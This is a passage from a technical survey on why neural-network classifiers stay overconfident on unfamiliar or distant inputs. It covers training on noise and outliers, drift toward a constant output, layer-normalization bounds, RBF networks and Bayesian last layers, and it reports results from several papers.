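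ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples made from real images, though the networks had not trained on such examples. Mean confidence fell from 100% to 37% on SVHN and to 63% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-10 it distinguished adversarial examples from ordinary test images no better than chance.

### Photographs of unfamiliar things

Training a network to give low confidence on noise may also lower its confidence on unfamiliar photographs, but Hein and colleagues found that this effect depends heavily on the training set.

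| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 55.1% | 43.5% |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 72.2% | 36.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
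| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, without similar classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 54.7% | 53.0% |

Training on noise greatly lowered the house-number network's confidence on images of classrooms, but not the CIFAR-10 network's. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a structure like that of the training images. CIFAR-10 consists of varied photographs, and the features that distinguish them from noise also appear in most other photographs. The network can therefore keep the penalty low by detecting whether an image is a photograph, without learning to lower its confidence on unfamiliar photographs.

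Some of the 75% confidence on letters is reasonable, because a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero and the letters that got the highest confidence did resemble digits. Resemblance explains less of the confidence in the ImageNet row, because Hein and colleagues had removed the classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

*In or Out?* reports the same gap in newer networks that had no special training on noise. It introduces NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs from 64 classes that are absent from ImageNet. Every image was inspected by hand, because popular test sets contain many objects from ImageNet classes. In two of those sets, such objects appeared in more than half of the sampled images. A confident label for such an image is often correct, as when a network recognizes oranges in the background of a picture of a bat.

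Even on the cleaned images, the confidence threshold accepted between 47% and 79% of unfamiliar photographs, depending on which of 26 networks it was applied to. The best detector overall, which measures distance in a transformer's feature space, accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with ImageNet's sea lions. It also accepted 84% of pictures of donuts, which resemble ImageNet's bagels.

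### Scaled noise after ACET

Hein and colleagues separately tested noise far from the training data by repeating their scaling experiment on the ACET networks. They again measured the scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence, then clipped the images to the valid pixel range.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
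| Median factor, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Valid images above 95% confidence, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

ACET changes the weights of a ReLU network but not the kind of function the network computes, so the theorem still applies unless the slopes are exactly equal. The penalty acts on noise images in or near the normal pixel range, so it doesn't train the network to equalize the slopes farther out.

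The MNIST network came close to doing so anyway. Its leading logit gained only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on average per unit of the factor, so the theorem is irrelevant to any input that could occur in practice. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, ACET left the median factor unchanged. Training had lowered that network's confidence on noise within the pixel range, but beyond that range its confidence approached certainty just as quickly as the ordinary network's.

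The SVHN result shows that a model trained with ACET can still be overconfident on inputs within the valid pixel range. At a factor of 49.8, 98% of the pixel values end up above 1, so clipping them to 1 makes the image almost entirely white. ACET's training noise has a mixture of light and dark areas, and a change of at most 0.3 per pixel can't turn it nearly white. Training on this noise lowered confidence on similar inputs, but half of the almost-white images still got more than 95% confidence. Similarly, the ResNet-50 that Gupta and colleagues retrained on evolved static could still be fooled by other kinds of images.

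### Real photographs as negative examples

If penalties work mainly near their examples, more varied examples should extend their effect to more of the input space. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used large collections of real images as these examples, or outliers. They trained a classifier normally, then fine-tuned it with an extra loss on the outliers, the cross-entropy between its output and a uniform distribution over the classes.

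When a network is already very confident, the loss used in outlier exposure has a much larger gradient than the CEDA penalty. Suppose that one of ten logits leads the other nine by 10. Reducing that lead by 1 lowers the CEDA penalty by less than 0.001, but it lowers the outlier exposure loss by about 0.9. The larger gradient is useful when fine-tuning a trained network, which may already be certain about many outliers.

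With outlier exposure, the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. These are averages over several kinds of unfamiliar image not in the outlier set. Some of the benefit carried over to very different inputs. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural images as outliers also got better at flagging emojis.

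The choice of outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues first tried using training images with added noise as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes, its area under the precision-recall curve for detection was 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50.

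Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made detection of noise slightly worse.

Random photographs are also poor examples of subtle faults. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that they were of little use in training a detector to find anomalies in images of manufactured products. A scratched part looks much more like an intact part than like a random photograph, so a boundary between products and photographs can easily group the scratched part with the intact parts.

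### Synthetic outliers closer to the data

Recent methods try to generate negative examples closer to the training data. An early attempt used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images, to make examples near the classifier's decision boundary. In a comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, this raised the detection figure for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and adding real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

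*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) generates outliers in a network's features instead of in pixels. The method finds the directions in which the features of the training data vary least and places outliers along them, since even a small step in such a direction can lead outside the normal range. The outliers should be far enough from real data for the network to separate them, but close enough for it to learn from them. The paper warns that an earlier method's outliers may not match real anomalies and may therefore generalize poorly. Working in features also has a limit, because no outlier can fit between a known class and an unfamiliar object whose features match it.

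*BootOOD* (2025) also makes its outliers from the training data, and it treats unfamiliar inputs that are similar in meaning to that data as the difficult case. Training a classifier to reject these inputs can interfere with its main task, because they share most of their useful features with the inputs it has to classify. BootOOD therefore detects outliers with an extra output that uses the length of the feature vector. The classifier itself can still be highly confident on an input that the detector rejects.

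### Noise before and after ordinary training

Training on noise can also have an effect as a separate stage before training on real data. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) first trained networks on Gaussian noise with random labels, drawing new noise and labels at every step. This left nothing to memorize, so the best strategy was to predict every class with equal probability. Cheon and Paik then trained the networks on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.

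They trace overconfidence to a network's random initial weights. They found that untrained networks often favor certain classes and are too confident about them, and that training on noise removes this bias. After training on CIFAR-10, the networks first trained on noise were less confident about images of house numbers and better at separating them from familiar images. Their confidence on ordinary test images was also closer to their accuracy, especially in deep networks with little training data.

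The networks had at most six layers with 256 units each, and the main analysis used only 1,000 to 4,000 training images. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they tested only small networks on fairly simple tasks. They expect the results to carry over to large models but did not test one. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a press release from KAIST, where they did the work, suggests that the method could apply to nearly all deep learning models.

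That would go well beyond the evidence. The method also doesn't rule out high confidence far from the training data, because these are ReLU networks with batch normalization, which is an affine operation once training is over. Later training on photographs does nothing to preserve the even predictions on noise, so whether they last depends on how much the weights change.

*Slumbering to Precision* (2026) adds a "sleep" phase after ordinary training, in which the network receives noise that matches the statistics of its training inputs. During this phase, the weights change according to which units are active together, without labels. The paper reports better calibration and suggests that the network now becomes confident in a class only when given a full pattern of evidence, which would address the problem of a few features being enough for a label. However, a network can become better calibrated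 on labeled examples and still be certain about adversarial noise.

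## Networks that level off or become less sure on unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers usually become somewhat less confident on unfamiliar inputs, even without extra training on noise or outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this in 2016 for both text and images. Their classifier of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative had a mean confidence of 62% on reviews of other products, where the minimum with two classes is 50%. A random film review got higher confidence than a random product review 95% of the time. The difference was much smaller when the unfamiliar text resembled the training text. A network trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles had a mean confidence of 93% on blogs, and a word from the *Journal* got higher confidence than a word from a blog only 61% of the time.

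In this section, "far away" means unfamiliar in content, except in the discussion of scaled inputs and layer normalization, where it means a large distance away.

### The best guess without an input

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a more specific pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts toward a constant. That constant tends to be close to the "optimal constant solution" (OCS), the best single answer for a network that has to ignore its input. Formally, it is the output f that minimizes the average training loss

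(L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)) / N,

where L is the loss and y₁ to y_N are the training labels.

The OCS depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. With squared error, it is the average training label. For networks that predict a bell curve instead of a single number, it is a wide curve that covers the range of training labels.

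A network that drifts toward the OCS therefore does not always become unsure. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, the OCS gives "healthy" a probability of 95%, so a network that had drifted all the way to it would label a picture of static as healthy with 95% confidence.

The loss can also make a network's default answer cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action on CIFAR-10, with 1 point for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Always choosing the same label gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to decline. As they added noise to the images, the networks declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined, since declining is never the correct label in its training data.

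### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one set of Amazon reviews, and tested them on data that differed from the training set, such as blurred photographs, sketches, animal breeds absent from it, or reviews by other customers. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. They trained the networks with cross-entropy, squared error, and a loss for predicting Gaussian distributions.

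They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. For all three losses, the networks' outputs moved closer to the OCS as this score rose.

The bell-curve networks predicted wider curves on less familiar inputs, so one of their outputs grew. This helps rule out a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just make all outputs smaller. Classifiers alone can't rule it out, because smaller logits would also make them less confident.

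The evidence for transformers is weaker. DistilBERT was the only transformer in these tests. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews by new customers that it misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs toward the OCS.

Most of the test images also belonged to one of the trained classes, since a sketch of a dog, for example, still counts as a dog. So the trend shows more about how networks respond to an unfamiliar style than to objects they have no label for.

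### Weaker signals inside the network

Each layer of a network multiplies its features by weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues suggest that after training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space, mainly those of the training images' features. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. After several layers, little of the signal is left and the biases determine most of the output.

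They checked this on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs:

- In the later layers, the signal after multiplication by the weights became weaker as the rotation or noise increased.
- A smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which the next layer responds most.
- When they set the signal near the end of the network to zero, the remaining biases alone produced an output close to the OCS.

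The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

They also proved a related result for deep ReLU networks under idealized training. In a sufficiently deep and wide network, each layer passes on little more than a single direction. If an input's features have little or no component along that direction in any one layer, the final output is small. The evidence that unfamiliar inputs have such features comes from the measurements, not the proof.

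It is less obvious why the biases should encode the OCS. Kang and colleagues proved that in a two-class network with a single bias at the end, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. If the two classes occur in the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set, the bias will be close to the OCS. Another possible reason, from *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), is that bias terms drive networks toward the OCS early in training.

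Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had already described a similar mechanism for classifiers. They point out that unfamiliar images usually produce final features that are weaker than normal or combined in unusual ways. Their simplified formula for the confidence is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−s(c + 1/(K − 1)))),

where K is the number of classes, s is the strength of the final features (their length as a vector) and c measures how well they match the pattern for the likeliest class. A perfect match has c = 1. The formula assumes that the patterns for the classes are spread evenly and that the features match all the other classes equally badly.

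Some values for ten classes show how far the features have to weaken before the confidence drops:

| Strength s | Match c | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 2.5 | 0.225 | 0.20 |

Halving only the strength or only the match leaves the confidence at 95% or more. This may be why average confidence on unfamiliar images is often lower than on familiar ones but still far too high.

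The even spread of the class patterns matters in practice. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three MNIST digits with the final weights frozen in various arrangements. All of them classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but their confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing well only if the weights were evenly spread or the network learned them.

One experiment tested how a network responds to the whole input space by training it on digits shrunk to black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels. The network was then given 2²⁷ random patterns, or about 134 million. For each digit, the five patterns classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had strokes that resembled the digit. This supports the idea that the network filters out most meaningless input. But there are 2⁸¹ possible patterns, so the sample covered only about 1 in 18 quadrillion.

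Pearce and colleagues also investigated why confidence sometimes fails. They trained ResNet18 networks on each of five image sets, using the other four as unfamiliar images. A score based on how evenly the network spread its probabilities ranked a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one 88.4% of the time, compared with 92.6% for a score based on how common the image's final features were among the training images.

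They attribute the difference of 4.2 points to unusual features that still produced high confidence, and the remaining 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose final features look just like those of familiar ones, which no score based on those features could catch. So for images with normal pixel values, overlapping features seem to be a bigger problem than runaway extrapolation. If they didn't estimate the density of the features accurately, though, some of the 7.4 points are due to unusual features instead.

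### Exceptions

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which the outputs moved away from the OCS. In one, the inputs were adversarial examples made from MNIST digits. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals by the usual score, but they produced stronger signals in every layer, and the network's outputs for them were farther from the OCS. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack moves an image's features into the directions the weights respond to most.

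The same explanation could apply to fooling images and adversarial noise, although the paper didn't test these. Searches for such images keep whatever raises the probability of a class, so they favor the rare inputs that produce strong signals. A network could therefore drift toward the OCS on typical unfamiliar inputs and still give near-certain labels to inputs found by such searches.

The other exception involved random noise rather than an attack. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the OCS when the images were blurred, but not when they contained impulse noise, which consists of scattered extreme pixels. The noise strengthened the signal in one of the network's internal layers and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An accidental corruption can therefore strengthen the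 signal if it resembles a learned feature. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict when the drift will occur.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses a related pattern to detect when a model for tabular data is likely to fail. A prior-fitted network (PFN) takes a labeled table as part of its input and predicts labels for new rows without retraining. The detector briefly fine-tunes the network's last stage to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some rows with known labels. On a familiar batch, these goals conflict because the network is confident in its predictions and many of them are right. On an unfamiliar batch, the network is less sure, so it can change its predictions without becoming less accurate on the rows with known labels.

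The conflict was weaker on unfamiliar batches for nine of the ten datasets measured. The proof that the method works covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets at the shifts tested.

### Strange content and growing size

This drift does not contradict the theorem that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as almost any input grows. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images but kept them at an ordinary size, and their proofs cover only inputs up to a fixed length. The theorem concerns inputs whose length increases without limit while their direction stays fixed.

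Both can be true of the same network. Take a two-class ReLU network whose only bias is a constant b added at the end. Multiplying the input by α multiplies the output of every hidden unit by α, so the gap between the logits is

d(αx) = α · g(x) + b,

where g(x) is the contribution of the unscaled input. Suppose that b is 0, that g is 6 for a typical training image and that it is 0.5 for a strange image of the same size. The network gives the training image a confidence of 0.998 and the strange one only 0.62. Multiplying the strange image by 10 raises its confidence to 0.993, and multiplying it by 20 raises it to 0.99995. Unfamiliar content makes the gap grow more slowly, but unless g is exactly zero, enough scaling makes up for it.

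Pearce and colleagues argue that plots of two-dimensional data have given people the wrong intuition. In two dimensions, the obvious way to get far from the data is to move outward, which means magnifying a training example. They see no obvious problem with magnification for images, text and audio, because their values have limited ranges. That reasoning doesn't apply to data such as the patient records discussed earlier.

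### One layer normalization

Layer normalization removes the effect of size directly. It takes the outputs of a layer for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 1, 2 and 6 become about −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do outputs of 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000.

After this step, the output vector of a layer with n units always has length √n. The later layers have fixed weights, so they can magnify it only by a limited amount. If the whole signal passes through a layer normalization, a trained network therefore has a finite maximum output, though that maximum could be enormous.

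Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that training on a given dataset keeps the expected output within a fixed limit. Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on the example x′ changes the network's output for x. The kernel is the inner product of two gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, one taken at x and the other at x′.

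In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays the same throughout training. Averaged over the random initial weights, the output of the trained network is

f(x) = a₁Θ(x, x₁) + a₂Θ(x, x₂) + … + a_NΘ(x, x_N),

where x₁ to x_N are the training inputs. The numbers a₁ to a_N depend on the training data but not on x. How the network extrapolates therefore depends on what happens to the kernel as x moves away.

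In a fully connected ReLU network without normalization, the kernel eventually grows in proportion to the length of x, so the output can stay bounded only if the growing terms cancel. Ziomek and colleagues showed that for some training sets, though not necessarily for all, the terms don't cancel. In their construction, all the training inputs are less than 90 degrees apart, and the output grows without limit along at least one direction.

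With at least one layer normalization anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. The reason is that it becomes a ratio of two quantities that grow equally fast with the length of x. Because the kernel is an inner product, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits it for any pair of inputs:

|Θ(x, x′)| ≤ √(Θ(x, x) · Θ(x′, x′)) ≤ C.

Putting this into the formula for the output gives

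|f(x)| ≤ C · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_N|).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the limit holds at any distance from the training data. It is looser for training sets that are larger, have larger target values or contain nearly identical inputs. Ziomek and colleagues note that it may be far from tight in typical cases. They extend the result to GELU and most other common activation functions.

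They tested the theory on ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each, trained on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the outputs of networks without normalization continued in a straight line, while those of networks with normalization soon leveled off. It made little difference whether the normalization came before the first hidden layer, the second or both.

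Leveling off is wrong for the straight line, which the unnormalized network continues correctly. But it helped on a more realistic task, predicting a structural property of proteins. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms. On larger proteins, the networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variation and the network without it explained 31%. On proteins in the training range, the networks with layer normalization explained 59% to 60% and the network without it explained 58%.

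Ziomek and colleagues also suggest a link to the OCS. With a very large number of input dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant for input vectors that are not too long, which would keep the output nearly constant too. Most pairs of training inputs would also be almost at right angles, so the condition they used to prove unlimited growth would rarely hold. Whether images are almost at right angles depends on the preprocessing. Pixel values between 0 and 1 are never negative, so two photographs can't be more than 90 degrees apart and are usually much closer, unless an average value is first subtracted from the pixels.

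### Why the guarantee depends on training

Proposition 3.4 in the paper by Ziomek and colleagues shows that layer normalization doesn't give the same guarantee for all weights that fit the training data. A network with layer normalization can have infinitely many weight settings that minimize the training loss, with no single limit that holds for all their outputs.

Suppose a network fits its training data perfectly and has one spare hidden unit after the normalization, which is off for every training example but on for some other inputs. The unit's outgoing weight has no effect on the training loss, so it could be 1, 1,000 or a million. Each choice gives the network a finite maximum output, but there is no limit on how large that maximum can be.

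Gradient descent wouldn't normally produce a weight of a million. As long as the unit stays off for all the training examples, the gradient for its outgoing weight is zero, so the weight keeps its small initial value. The theorem relies on training that starts from random weights and changes them only to fit the data. Its conclusion can fail if someone sets the weights by hand or trains the network to produce huge outputs on particular inputs.

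The theorem also applies only to networks that predict numbers and minimize the squared error. Training on squared error has a definite end point, where the outputs equal the targets, but cross-entropy can keep falling after every label is right. Every trained classifier with layer normalization still has a finite maximum for its logits because of the argument about vector length, but that maximum can keep rising as training continues.

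### Bounded logits and high confidence

A limit on the logits is also not a limit on confidence in any useful sense. Suppose that a classifier has ten classes and that its logits always lie between −5 and 5. Its confidence is highest when one logit is 5 and the other nine are −5:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9e⁻⁵) = 148.41 / 148.47 = 0.9996.

With 1,000 classes, the same limits still allow a confidence of 0.957. In general, if the logits lie between −B and B, the highest possible confidence with K classes is

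1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−2B)).

Capping a ten-class network's confidence at 50% would require a B of about 1.1, but the cap would also apply to familiar images. Allowing 99% confidence on familiar images requires a B of about 3.4, which allows the same confidence on static. To guarantee low confidence far from the data, the limit must tighten with distance, which some specially designed models aim to achieve.

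With layer normalization, the logits level off instead of growing toward infinity when an image is multiplied by a large number such as a thousand. Layer normalization does not determine how confident the network ends up, because the values the logits settle at depend on the image's direction and may correspond to a confidence of 0.3 or 0.9999.

Normalization might even raise confidence on unfamiliar images of ordinary size, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a short feature vector as long as a long one. To check for this, Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with layer normalization, with batch normalization and with neither, and found similar trends in all three. A likely reason is that normalization fixes the length of the features but not their direction, so the next layer can still fail to pass them on.

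### A straight line or a constant

According to Rocha and colleagues, a network's output far from the training data either continues along its last straight piece forever or levels off at a constant. It levels off when the network's activation functions do, as with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

ReLU and sigmoid networks were trained to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, then compared. A ReLU network that continues with a slope of 6 beyond x = 3 predicts 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the correct 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases. The sigmoid network's output leveled off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other, because its hidden units reached their limits one after another.

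A network that fell back on the OCS, the best constant guess, would output about 3, the average of x² between −3 and 3. These plateaus instead have heights that depend on which hidden units happen to be active at each end. A bounded output can therefore be as arbitrary as an unbounded one, and only the drift that Kang and colleagues describe leads to a reasonable default.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile that drift with unlimited growth by pointing out that the settings differ. They argue that in the networks Kang and colleagues studied, normalization limits the internal signals, high-dimensional inputs leave little besides the biases, and softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1.

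The last of these reasons doesn't distinguish the two outcomes for a classifier, because both can occur at once. A ReLU classifier's logits can keep changing linearly as inputs move further from the training data, while its confidence levels off at 1, which is constant but the opposite of cautious.

Rocha and colleagues consider a constant more dangerous than a straight line in one respect, since a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than one that is obviously too large. This concern applies to networks that predict a single number. If a network that estimates age outputs its training average for an unrecognizable photograph, a user cannot tell that output from an ordinary estimate. A classifier trained on equally common classes has less of this problem, because its best constant guess is an even spread of probabilities, which a user can recognize as a sign of uncertainty.

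## Models designed to be unsure far from the data

The design of some classifiers limits their confidence far from the training data, whatever they have learned. Researchers have proved such limits for radial basis function networks, Bayesian networks, classifiers with a special extra class, and classifiers combined with a model of how likely each input is. As in the proofs, "far" here means a large distance, except in tests on photographs, where it means unfamiliar content.

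### Radial basis function networks

Each hidden unit of a radial basis function (RBF) network stores a point called its center. The unit responds most strongly to inputs at the center, and its response falls toward zero with distance in every direction. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested five classifiers on random noise, and an RBF network was the only one that never gave any class a probability above 50%.

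Hein and colleagues thought this behavior was well known but could find no published proof, so they wrote one. In their version, every training example is a center, and the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = a_k1 · e^(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + a_kN · e^(−γ‖x − x_N‖²),

where ‖x − x₁‖ is the distance from the input to the first training example, the a's are weights, and γ sets how fast the responses fade.

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. No unit's response can then exceed e^(−γr²). The gap between two logits is therefore at most A · e^(−γr²), where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. If no gap is larger than g, softmax gives every class a probability between e^(−g)/K and e^g/K. All K probabilities are within ε of 1/K once e^g is at most 1 + Kε, which happens when

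r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

For example, with ten digit classes, γ = 0.1 and A = 1,000, limiting confidence to 11% means setting ε = 0.01. Then ln(1 + Kε) is 0.095, and A divided by this is about 10,500, which has a logarithm of 9.26. Dividing that by γ gives r² = 92.6, so any input at a distance of 9.6 or more from every training digit gets at most 11% confidence. The largest possible distance between two images of this size is 28, between an all-black and an all-white image.

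Making A ten times larger raises the required distance only to 10.8. The value of γ matters much more. With γ = 0.01, the distance becomes 30.4, and the guarantee no longer covers any valid image.

RBF networks never became standard for photographs, probably because the property that keeps their confidence low far from the data also makes them generalize poorly. The bound applies equally to static and to an oddly written 7 at a distance of 9.6 from every stored digit. Pixel distance is a poor guide to content, so a new photograph of a dog may be no closer to the stored dogs than to the stored trucks. Raising γ leaves many such photographs without a confident label, while lowering it weakens the guarantee.

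In practice, using all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs as centers would mean comparing every new image with each of them. If training has to find a smaller set of centers, a unit whose center starts far from every example responds to none of them and gets almost no gradient. Measuring distance in a network's learned features would help with recognition, but strange inputs such as the model metamers can have the same features as a photograph.

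Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

### Uncertainty about the last layer

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, although other values would fit the training data almost as well. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights and averages predictions across that distribution. Near the training data, the predictions from plausible weights mostly agree, because those weights all fit the same examples. Far from the data, the predictions can differ widely, and averaging them then lowers the confidence.

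Kristiadi and colleagues proved that replacing only the last layer's fixed weights with a probability distribution is enough to keep a two-class ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. Their main method, a Laplace approximation, requires no retraining. It centers a bell curve on the layer's trained weights, and the curve is narrow in directions where a change would quickly increase the loss and wider in the others.

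Let φ be the features that enter the last layer, μ the trained weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the bell curve. The difference between the two logits then has mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging over the curve gives a probability of approximately 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ).

When someone multiplies the input by a growing number, the features eventually grow in proportion to it. The numerator grows at the same rate, but so does the square root, so z levels off. Its size in the limit is at most

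‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ),

where λ is the variance of the weights in the direction in which they vary least. This follows because μ·φ is at most ‖μ‖ times the length of φ, while the variance is at least λ times the square of that length.

A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. With a single feature and a mean weight of 1, the limiting confidence is 0.63 if the weight's standard deviation is 3, 0.83 if it is 1, and 0.9997 if it is 0.2. The last limit satisfies the theorem but is of no practical use.

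Widening the curve lowers confidence everywhere, including on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues set the width through one number, the variance the weights are assumed to have before training. They looked for a value that kept predictions good on held-out familiar images and uncertain on uniform noise. The table shows mean confidence for networks trained on two easily confused classes from each dataset. The noise images have every pixel value multiplied by 100.

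| Two classes from | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, Bayesian | Scaled noise, ordinary | Scaled noise, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

Three of the four confidence figures for noise are close to the minimum of 50%, but the correction also lowers confidence on familiar images by about 20 percentage points or more. In the formula, the correction doesn't change the sign of the logit difference, so it doesn't change any labels.

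The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and experiments with the full datasets gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, mean confidence was 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but 99.9% for MNIST, practically the same as without the Bayesian treatment. A more elaborate approximation that covered all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6% but raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 61.8%. It also took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer method and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

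### Variance that grows faster

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the remaining overconfidence to how fast the mean and variance of the logits grow. If an input is multiplied by α, the mean logit grows like α and its variance like α², so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. The variance has to grow faster than α² for the confidence to fall to 1/K.

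They solve this by adding a random function with a mean of zero to each logit. The function can be pictured as ReLU units at every position c along a line going outward from the origin, each with a small random weight. At position x, only the units with c below x are on, and each adds an amount proportional to (x − c)² to the variance. Summing over all positions between 0 and x gives a variance proportional to x³/3. The growth is cubic because more units switch on as x increases, whereas a network with finitely many units eventually has no more to switch on.

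The effect can be slow. Suppose a two-class network's logit difference has mean 3α and variance α² from the Bayesian last layer, and the random function adds 0.01α³ to the variance.

| Factor α | Ordinary | Bayesian last layer | With added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.967 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.809 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.538 |

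In this example, the extended model's confidence rises at first and is still about 99% at ten times the original distance. A larger added variance would make the confidence start to fall closer to the data.

The theorem covers any number of classes K and any input other than zero, and the limit is exactly 1/K. It relies on two approximations. One treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values, and the other replaces the average of the softmax with a simpler formula. When experiments on four image datasets used averages over random samples instead, confidence also fell to about 1/K, at fairly small scaling factors.

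The method works on a trained Bayesian network and adds little computation. It barely affects predictions near the origin, where the training data should lie after centering and scaling, so it does little to reduce confidence on unnatural inputs that also lie there.

To improve on this, Kristiadi and colleagues also added random functions of the network's hidden features. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that passed it, averaged over five test sets. Compared with using the Bayesian last layer alone, adding the random functions lowered this share from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but only from 69.5% to 65.8% for CIFAR-100 and from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning the added variance on smoothed noise lowered the share further, to 63.0% for CIFAR-100 and 24.2% for CIFAR-10, but made calibration slightly worse.

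### An extra class that outgrows the others

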